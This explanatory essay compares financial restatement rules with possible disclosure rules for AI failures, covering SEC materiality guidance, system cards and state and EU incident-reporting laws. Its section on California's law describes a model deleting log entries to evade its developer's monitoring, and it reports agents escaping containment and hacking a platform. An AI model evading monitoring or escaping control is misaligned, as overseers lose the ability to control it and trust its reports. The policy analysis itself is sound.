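# Designing disclosure rules for AI failures on the model of financial restatements

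## How companies correct errors in published accounts

A financial restatement corrects an error in a company's published accounts. Listed companies in the United States publish quarterly and annual accounts, and investors, lenders and analysts act on them. When a company finds a mistake, the rules determine whether it must warn the public and reissue the old accounts or may correct the figures with less notice. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets, writes the disclosure rules. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, sets the accounting standards. People who write rules for artificial intelligence face a related problem, because AI developers also publish statements that outsiders rely on and that sometimes turn out to be wrong.

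In accounting, a wrong figure is an error only if it results from a mathematical mistake, a misapplication of accounting standards, or the oversight or misuse of facts that existed when the company prepared the statements. *Assessing Materiality* (Munter, 2022), a statement by the SEC's then acting chief accountant, cites this definition from the FASB. If a lender expected 2 percent of its borrowers to default and 4 percent did, it would normally change its estimate without correcting its earlier accounts. If it had overlooked default data already in its files, however, it would have an error to correct.

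### An error comes to light

Tarrow Pumps, an invented manufacturer, reports a pre-tax profit of about $200 million every year. While preparing the accounts for year 5, a member of the finance staff notices that the payroll software has never counted the paid leave that workers at one plant have earned but not yet taken. Tarrow owes its workers for this leave, and the software has missed $4 million of expense in each of the five years. The published profits for years 1 to 4 are therefore each $4 million too high, and the draft balance sheet for year 5 understates Tarrow's debt to its staff by $20 million.

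Here the company's own controls caught the mistake, but the auditor, the outside accounting firm that examines the accounts, could also have found it. Management first judges whether the error is material, meaning whether it would matter to a reasonable person relying on the accounts. Management's judgment needs the auditor's agreement, and the audit committee, a group of directors who oversee financial reporting, also weighs it. All of them have a stake in the outcome. Munter pointed out that a restatement can bring lawsuits, a lower share price, damage to reputation and the recovery of executives' pay, and he told companies and auditors to set those consequences aside and judge the error as an investor would.

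### Why materiality has no fixed cutoff

The main guidance on materiality is the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). Staff bulletins are not binding rules, but SEC staff follow them when they review companies' filings. Under Bulletin 99, an error is material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable person would consider it important. Under the Supreme Court's equivalent test in securities cases, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would have thought that it "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available."

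Accountants treated an error as immaterial if it changed an item by less than 5 percent, unless the circumstances were egregious, such as theft by senior managers. Applied to net income, this became the "5 percent of earnings" rule of thumb. SEC staff wrote Bulletin 99 to stop companies from relying on the rule alone. In the bulletin's opening example, errors overstate a company's net income by 4 percent, and its managers and auditor conclude that the accounts can stand because no item is off by more than 5 percent. The staff rejected that reasoning. They did not object to using a percentage as a first step, but found no basis in law or in the accounting literature for stopping there.

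The test is whether a reader would care about the error, so the answer depends on what the reader uses the figure for. A $4 million error is small for a company with a $200 million profit, but large for one that lost $1 million and reported a profit of $3 million. The FASB considered a numerical formula and rejected it, reasoning that only people with all the facts can make the judgment. A fixed threshold would also show managers how much they could misstate earnings without crossing it. The SEC staff thought investors would want to know if a company had deliberately misstated its earnings by just less than the threshold.

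Bulletin 99 has a list of nine considerations that may make a small misstatement material:

- whether the item can be measured precisely or is an estimate, and how imprecise the estimate is;
- whether the misstatement masks a change in earnings or another trend;
- whether it hides a failure to meet analysts' consensus forecast;
- whether it turns a loss into a profit, or a profit into a loss;
- whether it concerns a part of the business that the company has presented as important;
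- whether it affects compliance with regulation;
- whether it affects compliance with loan terms or other contracts;
- whether it raises managers' pay, for example by triggering a bonus;
- whether it conceals an unlawful transaction.

The list is not exhaustive, and any one item can change whether an error is material. Suppose analysts had expected Tarrow to earn $198 million in year 3. Tarrow reported $200 million, but the true figure was $196 million. The 2 percent error hid a missed forecast, so management would struggle to call it immaterial.

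A company with several errors must judge whether each one is material on its own, and then whether they are material together. It may not offset one error against another, so a material overstatement of revenue remains material even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves profit unchanged. Managers also may not make small misstatements on purpose. Federal law requires companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail," so an intentional misstatement can be unlawful even when it is immaterial.

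In 2022, Munter complained that companies had begun to use the list for the opposite purpose, arguing to his staff that qualitative considerations made a large error immaterial. He replied that the larger the error, the harder it is for such considerations to outweigh it. He was equally unpersuaded when companies argued that others in their industry had made the same mistake, or that investors no longer looked at the old accounts.

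In practice, the 5 percent rule of thumb is not a firm cutoff, although the manuals of most large audit firms give that impression. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, a 2019 study by Acito, Burks and Johnson, examined the explanations that companies gave in response to 108 SEC letters asking how they had assessed an error. Most of the companies had judged the error immaterial. Yet in about half of the explanations the error had misstated at least one period's earnings by 23.7 percent or more, and in three quarters by at least 7.9 percent. The SEC tends to ask about hard cases, however, and in about half of the periods above 5 percent, earnings were abnormally low or close to zero, which inflates any percentage. The study also examined a much larger database without that selection, in which 25.9 percent of the years that companies had corrected by revision were above 5 percent.

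### Two ways to measure the same error

Judging whether an error is material requires measuring it first, and there are two valid ways to measure an error that builds up over time. The table shows both results for Tarrow, each as a share of one year's profit.

| Year | Error arising in the year | Error accumulated to date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 million (2%) | $4 million (2%) |
| 2 | $4 million (2%) | $8 million (4%) |
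| 3 | $4 million (2%) | $12 million (6%) |
| 4 | $4 million (2%) | $16 million (8%) |
| 5 | $4 million (2%) | $20 million (10%) |

Accountants call the first measurement the rollover approach and the second the iron curtain approach. Until 2006, many companies used only one of them, and each misses some errors.

A company that looks only at the error added each year sees an error of 2 percent every time and can leave the mistake uncorrected indefinitely while the false balance grows. SEC staff knew of companies that had let such a balance grow until removing it would have distorted a whole year's profit. Some of those companies then concluded that it should stay on the books permanently.

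The iron curtain approach, which measures the accumulated error in the balance sheet, detects a growing error but not the distortion that correcting it can cause in a single year's profit. If Tarrow charges the full $20 million to year 5, its balance sheet is right at the end of that year and the approach shows no error, even though year 5's profit has been reduced by $16 million of expense that belongs to years 1 to 4.

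Under the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), a company has to measure the error both ways and adjust its accounts if either result is material. The staff's example follows the same pattern as Tarrow's, with an error of $20 a year that adds up to $100 by the fifth year.

### Three routes to a correction

The lightest correction is a catch-up adjustment, in which the company corrects the whole error with one entry in the current period and leaves the past figures unchanged. It may do this only if the error is immaterial to the past periods and the entry is immaterial to the current one. If Tarrow's software had missed $200,000 a year, a single charge of $1 million would have corrected the error. The public sees very little of such an adjustment, perhaps a paragraph in the notes to the accounts, and has no restated columns to compare. A company may also leave an immaterial error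 uncorrected, within the limits on deliberate misstatement.

The food company Sara Lee made such an adjustment in its 2009 annual report. It disclosed that correcting earlier errors, mostly in income tax, had cut that year's net income by $12 million, and that management believed the errors were immaterial. SEC staff asked for the analysis supporting that view. Sara Lee's 13-page reply showed that the errors had exceeded 5 percent of net income in several periods, and the correspondence ended there.

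Tarrow cannot easily correct its error this way, because the catch-up entry would distort the profit for year 5 by 8 percent. If management and the auditor think that distortion is material but the 2 percent error in each earlier year is not, the company makes a revision restatement, or "little r." It corrects the earlier years' figures where they appear for comparison in its next report and explains the change in a footnote. It does not amend the old reports or issue a warning. Readers can easily miss a revision. Acito and colleagues found that 83 percent of companies in a sample did not label the changed columns on the face of the statements. Revisions are more common than reissuances. The law firm Mayer Brown reported 4,441 revisions and 1,352 reissuances from 2013 to 2022.

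A revision also has no deadline of its own, because companies include it in their next regular report. The wait could become longer under an SEC proposal to move companies from quarterly to twice-yearly reporting. As of August 8, 2026, 99.5 percent of more than 170,000 comment letters opposed the proposal, according to a tally in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*.

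A company must issue a reissuance restatement, or "Big R," if the error is material to the accounts already published. Tarrow would have had to issue one if the missing expense had been $30 million a year, or if the $4 million had hidden the missed forecast in year 3. It would have had to tell investors to stop relying on the old accounts, then either amend the old filings or set out the restatement in detail in the current one, with the word "restated" above the corrected columns. Munter added that a revision is also a restatement under accounting standards, whatever companies prefer to call it. The practical difference for shareholders is that a revision comes without a warning to stop relying on the old accounts.

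### The non-reliance notice

Companies give that warning on Form 8-K, which they use to report important events between regular reports. The SEC added the relevant part, Item 4.02, in 2004. A company must file when its board, a board committee or an authorized officer concludes that investors should no longer rely on published accounts because of an error in them. The notice must include the date of that conclusion, the accounts and periods affected, a brief description of the known facts, and whether the company has discussed the matter with its auditor. It doesn't have to include corrected figures, so Tarrow could file it months before finishing the recalculation.

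The company must file the notice within four business days of reaching its conclusion. If Tarrow's accountant spots the payroll fault in early January but the audit committee does not reach its conclusion until a Monday in late February, the notice is due that Friday. Before 2004, companies had five business days or 15 calendar days to file a Form 8-K, depending on the event. The SEC first proposed two business days and moved to four after companies objected. It had reviewed about 68,000 filings and found that companies had already been making 74 percent of them within four business days.

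The auditor can also trigger disclosure. If the auditor advises the company to prevent further reliance on a past audit report, the company must disclose that advice. It must also ask the auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account, and publish the letter within two business days of receiving it.

A company has to file the warning separately from its regular reports. It may usually report an event in its quarterly or annual report if the event falls in the four business days before that report. SEC staff guidance on the form (SEC, 2017) lists only two exceptions, non-reliance and a change of auditor. Tarrow therefore could not use its annual report to give the warning.

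The SEC was more forgiving about lateness. A company that reaches its own conclusion does not commit securities fraud just by missing the deadline, and once it has caught up on its filings, it can still use a simpler procedure for selling new securities. The SEC reasoned that managers may have to make hard judgments about materiality very quickly. The protection from fraud liability ends when the next regular report is due, and it never covers a false statement in the notice.

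### Published claims about AI models

AI developers also publish statements for others to rely on. They usually release a new model with a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, testing and safeguards. The card may state that the model refuses a certain class of dangerous request, or that it stayed below some level of risk in testing. Customers, researchers and regulators use these safety claims somewhat as investors use a profit figure. After release, people use the model in ways that no test covered. Some claims turn out to have been false from the start, because a test was faulty or a safeguard did not work as described. Others are true at release but become false later, when someone finds a way around a safeguard or the developer changes the model. A model can also cause harm that its developer made no claim about, in which case there is no published statement to correct.

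## How far the accounting model fits AI failures

A rule on AI failures could cover harmful events or published safety claims that turn out to be false. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) includes this among 9,001 AI incidents from public databases, and it was harmful regardless of what Google had published about Gemini. A hypothetical developer might report in a system card that its model refused 99 percent of requests for help with hacking, and an engineer might later find that the scoring script counted garbled answers as refusals. Customers would then be relying on a wrong number, even if the model had harmed no one.

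Restatement rules deal with errors in reported figures. Tarrow Pumps has to correct its accounts because its software miscounted, whether or not any investor lost money. If one of Tarrow's plants burned down, shareholders would want to know, but last year's reported profit would still be right, so Tarrow would have nothing to restate.

Laws on AI incidents mostly cover events rather than incorrect statements. This is largely true of the EU AI Act's "serious incidents" and California's "critical safety incidents." Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have. They distinguish incidents from "issues," which are flaws in a system that can lead to an incident once the system is in use. The garbled answers fit neither definition well, because the flaw was in the test rather than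 the model.

California and the EU do regulate revisions to one kind of published document, the safety framework, in which a developer sets out how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. California law requires large developers to publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to send each update to the EU's AI Office. Neither requires developers to list what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across successive versions of these frameworks and found that 64 percent of the material changes were not fully identified in developers' own explanations. Developers were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. A language model did the first round of coding and Zhu was the only human to check it, so the exact figures deserve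 some caution.

A framework, however, is a promise about future conduct, and a developer can change it without having been wrong. A system card is much closer to a set of accounts because it reports how a particular model performed.

### Matching the parts

| Financial reporting | AI models | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Published accounts | Safety claims, mostly in system cards | Well: outsiders rely on both, and both can be wrong from the start |
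| Accounting standards | Evaluation methods | Poorly: developers largely choose their own tests |
| Auditor | Outside assessor | Partly: assessors exist, but developers can often publish without one |
| Investor | Customers, users, regulators and the public | Poorly: many affected people never see the claim |

The auditor's role matters because companies write their own reports in both fields. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reason to present their systems favorably and disclose selectively. It suggests voluntary remedies, including third-party audits and checks by the platforms that host models, whereas a listed company must have its annual accounts audited.

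### Where the match is weakest

Accountants can recognize many errors because they share a standard to check the figures against. AI developers have no agreed way to measure how often a model refuses hacking requests, so two competent teams could test the same model and get different rates. But only part of the accounting definition of an error depends on a standard. The definition also covers mathematical mistakes, like the one the faulty scoring script made, and overlooked facts that existed at the time of publication, such as failed test runs in a developer's own files. A regulator could require corrections in both cases now by checking the published results against the developer's stated method.

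A correction rule for AI would work only if developers described their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. It would also reward vagueness, since a claim that a model is "robust", with no figure given, is very hard to prove false. A listed company can't avoid correction this way because it has to publish a profit figure. The AI rule would probably need a companion rule on what a system card must contain.

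A model's behavior also varies from one attempt to the next. Wei and Heim point out that developers may be able to patch a security hole, whereas unsafe behavior is probabilistic and harder to remove from the model itself. One bad answer therefore proves little about a claim that the developer stated as a rate. Suppose a system card reports 5 failures in 1,000 test prompts, or 0.5 percent. That result is consistent with a true rate between about 0.2 and 1.2 percent. Even if the true rate were exactly 0.5 percent, a million similar requests from the public would produce about 5,000 failures, and the card would still be correct. If the developer repeated the test on the same model and got 100 failures, chance would not plausibly explain the difference, and the developer would have to find out which result was mistaken. If a developer instead writes that its model refuses such requests, without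 giving a rate, a single failure can disprove the claim.

Updates cause a different difficulty. Accounts describe a year that is over, but someone reading a system card wants to know about the model running today, which the developer may have changed several times since the card was written. Tying each claim to a date and a version solves part of this. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes that a system card list, or at least link to, all the security and safety issues the developer has fixed in the current version. That list would leave out flaws the developer has found but can't yet fix, which users arguably need to hear about most. The non-reliance notice is a better template for disclosing those flaws, because a company can file one before it has corrected its figures.

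The accounting model is less useful when a true claim later becomes false, because later events do not make old accounts erroneous. An AI disclosure rule would have to go further and cover such claims, since people keep relying on a safety claim for as long as the model is available.

The mismatch between investors and the public is harder to fix. Many people harmed by AI systems have never read a system card and did not choose to use the model. Allmendinger and colleagues measured how often companies disclose the risks of such harms when disclosure depends on what matters to an investor. They could compare 1,901 of their incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described in SEC filings before and after the incident. In half of these cases, no company involved had disclosed that type of risk in either period. Companies had disclosed the risk type for 67 percent of system failures,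 such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. In one of the undisclosed cases, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent.

Companies have broadened their warnings since the release of ChatGPT. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But from 2024 onward, 96 percent of incidents involving harm to society still had no matching disclosure.

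Allmendinger and colleagues studied warnings about risk, not corrections of false claims, so their results count against the investor-based test of materiality more than against restatement itself. A legislator could keep restatement and ask instead whether an error would matter to a reasonable user, or to someone the model affects. The researchers favor a move toward such a test, which they call "impact materiality." It would help the Turkish outlets only if Google had published a claim about its search changes that proved false. Otherwise, only a rule about events could cover the harm.

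### Learning from aviation and other industries

Event reporting has a long record outside AI. Wei and Heim reviewed it in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They organized the review around seven choices a reporting system's designer has to make. The last column of the table shows how the SEC's non-reliance notice would fit the same scheme.

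| Choice | Options | Non-reliance notice |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding companies accountable | Stopping reliance on wrong figures |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, outside groups, governments | The company, to the public |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | None of these: an error in published accounts |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | An error, with or without losses |
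| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open |
| Action after the report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Immediate public disclosure, with regulatory action possible |

Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People report more freely when they do not expect a penalty. The best-known example is the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System. The airline regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), arranged for NASA to run it because NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that other sources missed.

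The railroad regulator copied the design, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. Wei and Heim suspect that an AI program could also attract few participants. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, and the harms from general-purpose models are spread over many industries. Labor unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

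Aviation-style reporting can still collect information that a correction rule would never produce. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm. Such near misses can expose a hazard before it injures someone, but most would not contradict anything the organization had published. However, a confidential report to NASA, unlike a non-reliance notice, does not tell anyone to stop relying on a particular claim.

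In 2024, the Georgetown research center CSET argued for combining mandatory reports of specified incidents, voluntary reports of others, reports from the public, and investigations of significant cases by an independent agency. It drew partly on experience in healthcare, where voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. A duty to correct safety claims could supplement these channels.

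### An AI item in securities filings

An event triggers the SEC's cyber-incident filing, which companies make through the financial disclosure system. Since 2023 a listed company has had to report a material cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K, the form it also uses for a non-reliance notice, within four business days of judging the incident material. Companies have some choice over which item of Form 8-K to use. A company's annual report must also describe how it manages cyber risk.

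*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), a Social Science Research Council policy brief, proposes the same arrangement for AI. It says the cyber rule and strong enforcement have made companies' reports more timely and comparable, but it gives no figures. The proposal would add an AI-incident item to Form 8-K and a section on AI to the annual report. The SEC would also issue guidance on which AI incidents are material and bring cases against companies that mislead investors about AI.

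A company would have to file when an AI failure had a meaningful effect on its business. The examples include a model that misprices loans and the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. The developer with the faulty scoring script might have nothing to report, at least until customers left or sued. The guidance would cover significant changes to safety guardrails, which brings the proposal closer to safety claims, but the test would still be whether the information matters to an investor.

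Strauss and colleagues also examined how companies already use the form. They collected 7,856 filings about AI from November 2022 to September 2025 and found that most concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and licensing deals. About two thirds of the filings they could classify were positive in tone, and risks rarely appeared. A small language model classified the filings, but the imbalance is large enough that it would remain even if the model made a fair number of mistakes.

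At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares, so the new items would not have applied to either. The brief therefore also called for tighter limits on how much money a company can raise privately before it must report like a listed one. Anthropic began trading on November 19, 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing but had not set a date when it announced the filing, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain*. Securities law now covers more of the industry, but a developer's duties under it still depend on how the developer raises money, which has little to do with how dangerous its models are. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, collected before Anthropic's listing, 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved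 no company registered with the SEC.

Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), two of the brief's writers, also argued in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that corporate filings should cover the risks of a commercial technology and not the prospect of a runaway superintelligence. Anthropic went further and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company wrote at length about the risks to investors but said little about the risks to everyone else.

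The SEC has shown no interest in a special AI rule. In December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee complained of a "lack of consistency" in companies' AI disclosures and recommended guidance on them (Crowell & Moring, *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, replied that companies must already disclose such information if it is material (Bloomberg Government, *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies*, 2025). He was still arguing against "disclosure checklists" the following spring (Goodwin, *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI*, 2026).

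### Whether broad mandates produce useful information

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects more generally to reporting mandates. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), he warned that sweeping requirements would burden developers and could yield information that is not "all that useful." He preferred a focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. The director of US AI governance at The Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national AI incident database, similarly suggested mandatory reports only for grave events, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure, and voluntary reports for near misses.

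Securities filings give Thierer's worry some support. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that after the SEC's 2011 cybersecurity guidance, companies began warning of cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the warnings became less predictive of later breaches. AI warnings look similar. In 845 of the incidents Allmendinger and colleagues studied, a company had disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. In 746 of those cases, the company left the relevant passage unchanged after the incident or edited it without adding anything about that risk.

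Narrow rules can fail too. Wei and Heim describe state laws that required companies to report data breaches but exempted encrypted data. Companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

A duty to correct safety claims is narrow in a different way, because it applies only when a specific published statement is wrong. The developer with the faulty scoring script would have to name and withdraw the 99 percent figure, and a general warning that AI models make mistakes would not be enough.

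## Which AI failures current law requires developers to report

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires companies training the most powerful AI models to report certain failures to the state. The European Union has one reporting duty for AI systems in sensitive uses and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Congress has passed no equivalent. Anyone drafting a duty to correct safety claims has to start from these laws' definitions of a reportable failure, most of which require that harm has already happened.

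### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in 2026. It covers "frontier developers," meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the state can seek a civil penalty only from a "large" one, which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Hospitals that use a frontier model and startups that build apps on one have no duty to report.

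The full statute is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws. It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model responds.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
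3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk." Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

The act requires developers to report theft of weights or loss of control only if at least one person dies or is injured, even if the injury is minor. It does not define "loss of control."

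"Catastrophic risk" has a much higher threshold. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

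Harm from a catastrophic risk can be purely financial, but it apparently has to be enormous, because a risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage has hardly materialized if neither occurs. The wording leaves a little doubt, since the thresholds describe the risk rather than the resulting harm.

These thresholds can produce odd results. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and does $900 million of damage to other companies' computers but injures no one. The developer would not have to report a loss of control, because no one was hurt, and the damage would fall short of $1 billion. If the same escape caused one technician to break a wrist, the developer would have to report it.

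Deception of the developer is the only one of the four events that requires no harm. For example, a company might use its own unreleased model to write code, and the model might delete log entries so that the monitoring software will not flag what it has done. The company must report this if the behavior demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, but the act provides no way to measure the increase, and the company makes the first judgment itself. The act makes an exception for tests designed to elicit deception, but the exception would not obviously apply if the model had deleted the entries during an ordinary test of its coding ability.

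A model that deceives a customer, or attacks another company without deceiving its own developer, does not meet this part of the definition. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

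The reporting requirement covers unreleased models, because the definition of a frontier model depends on training, not release. Developers must state in an incident report whether the incident involved internal use. They file these reports confidentially through a state portal that the public can also use, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

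SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a second, slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident. Under this definition, theft of model weights counts if it causes property loss, even without an injury, and the model can be below the 10²⁶ threshold. The definition helps determine which employees the act protects, but it does not change what a company has to report.

### Proposals to widen the California definition

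The California legislature justified incident reporting partly as a way to inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks." *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and says California should ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law's current definition of a reportable incident suits that purpose poorly because three of its four parts require a report only after harm has occurred.

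SB 53 requires California's technology department to review each year whether the law's definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still cover the right models and companies. The first review is due by January 1, 2027. The department is not required to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

Several parties have pushed to change that definition. In August 2026, OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53 that would expand the law's safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to study a wider definition that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents," among them the ones developers had recently reported (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The resulting recommendations include expanded incident reporting (Governor of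 California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

These are still proposals. On December 1, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he planned an executive order to help agencies prepare for them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he wants to put "full incident reporting" into law. A wider definition would probably cover more escapes and hacks that injure no one, but not necessarily false test results, which these laws do not count as incidents.

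### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois adopted the same four-part definition, almost word for word. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The legislature then amended it to match California's law more closely, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists its effective date as January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's act.

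The thresholds for computing power and revenue are also the same, so a developer that must report an incident in California will usually have to report it in New York and Illinois too. The duty differs mainly in when it begins. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A company in those two states could not wait to report until its internal investigation had removed all doubt.

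New York's act, whose amended text appears in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which will exclude few widely available models. The act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI. The other significant difference is that New York's financial regulator, which will house the office that receives the reports, may add reporting and publication requirements by regulation.

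In Illinois, developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Large developers must publish a safety framework from 2028 and hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires them to publish their risk-assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims." This requirement, which California and New York lack, could make false claims easier to find, but it does not oblige anyone to correct them.

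### Two duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly than the American laws. Under Article 3 of the Act, it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
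- serious harm to property or the environment.

A hiring system that unlawfully rejected applicants because of their ethnicity could therefore cause a serious incident under the European rule, but it would fall far short of the reporting thresholds in the three state laws. The European rule still requires that the harm has occurred, so a near miss does not count.

Under Article 73, a company that provides a "high-risk" AI system must tell national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules, about any serious incident. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk merely because it is powerful. The duty applies to systems on the EU market, so it does not cover a model that a developer keeps in-house.

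No provider has yet had to report an incident under Article 73. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Commission drafted its guidance on Article 73 before that change. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced the draft, with a reporting template, on September 26, 2025, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) gives November 7 as the deadline for comments. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Commission's Omnibus proposal still listed the guidance as under preparation. The Commission may since have replaced the draft's definitions, so it is worth checking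 before borrowing them.

Article 55 is the part of the Act closest to the American laws. It covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is one tenth of the American one, and there is no revenue test. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not delay it.

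The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets reporting deadlines for each kind of harm on the Act's list and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. A provider that signs the code would therefore have to report some thefts that injured no one, which SB 53 does not require. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. According to the certification company AI CERTs, the draft guidance on Article 73 keeps incidents under Article 55 in a separate reporting channel.

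### What federal law requires in the United States

No federal statute requires AI developers to report failures of their models. Narrower duties cover particular products and events, but none applies to a company simply because it trains frontier models. Manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries, for example, and companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving, whether or not the software is AI. A listed company may also have to disclose a material cybersecurity incident to its investors.

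At the Illinois signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass a similar law, the Daily Herald reported. Newsom's September order similarly described federal action as "not forthcoming."

The federal government has instead tried to limit state laws. In December 2025, President Trump announced a policy of creating a "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI and directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with it, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) reported in November that the department's AI litigation task force was targeting California's laws, among others.

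An executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute, but a federal statute could displace one. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three states can also let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's own if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. Illinois can do this only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

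### The reporting laws compared

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Do near misses count? | Do internal models count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
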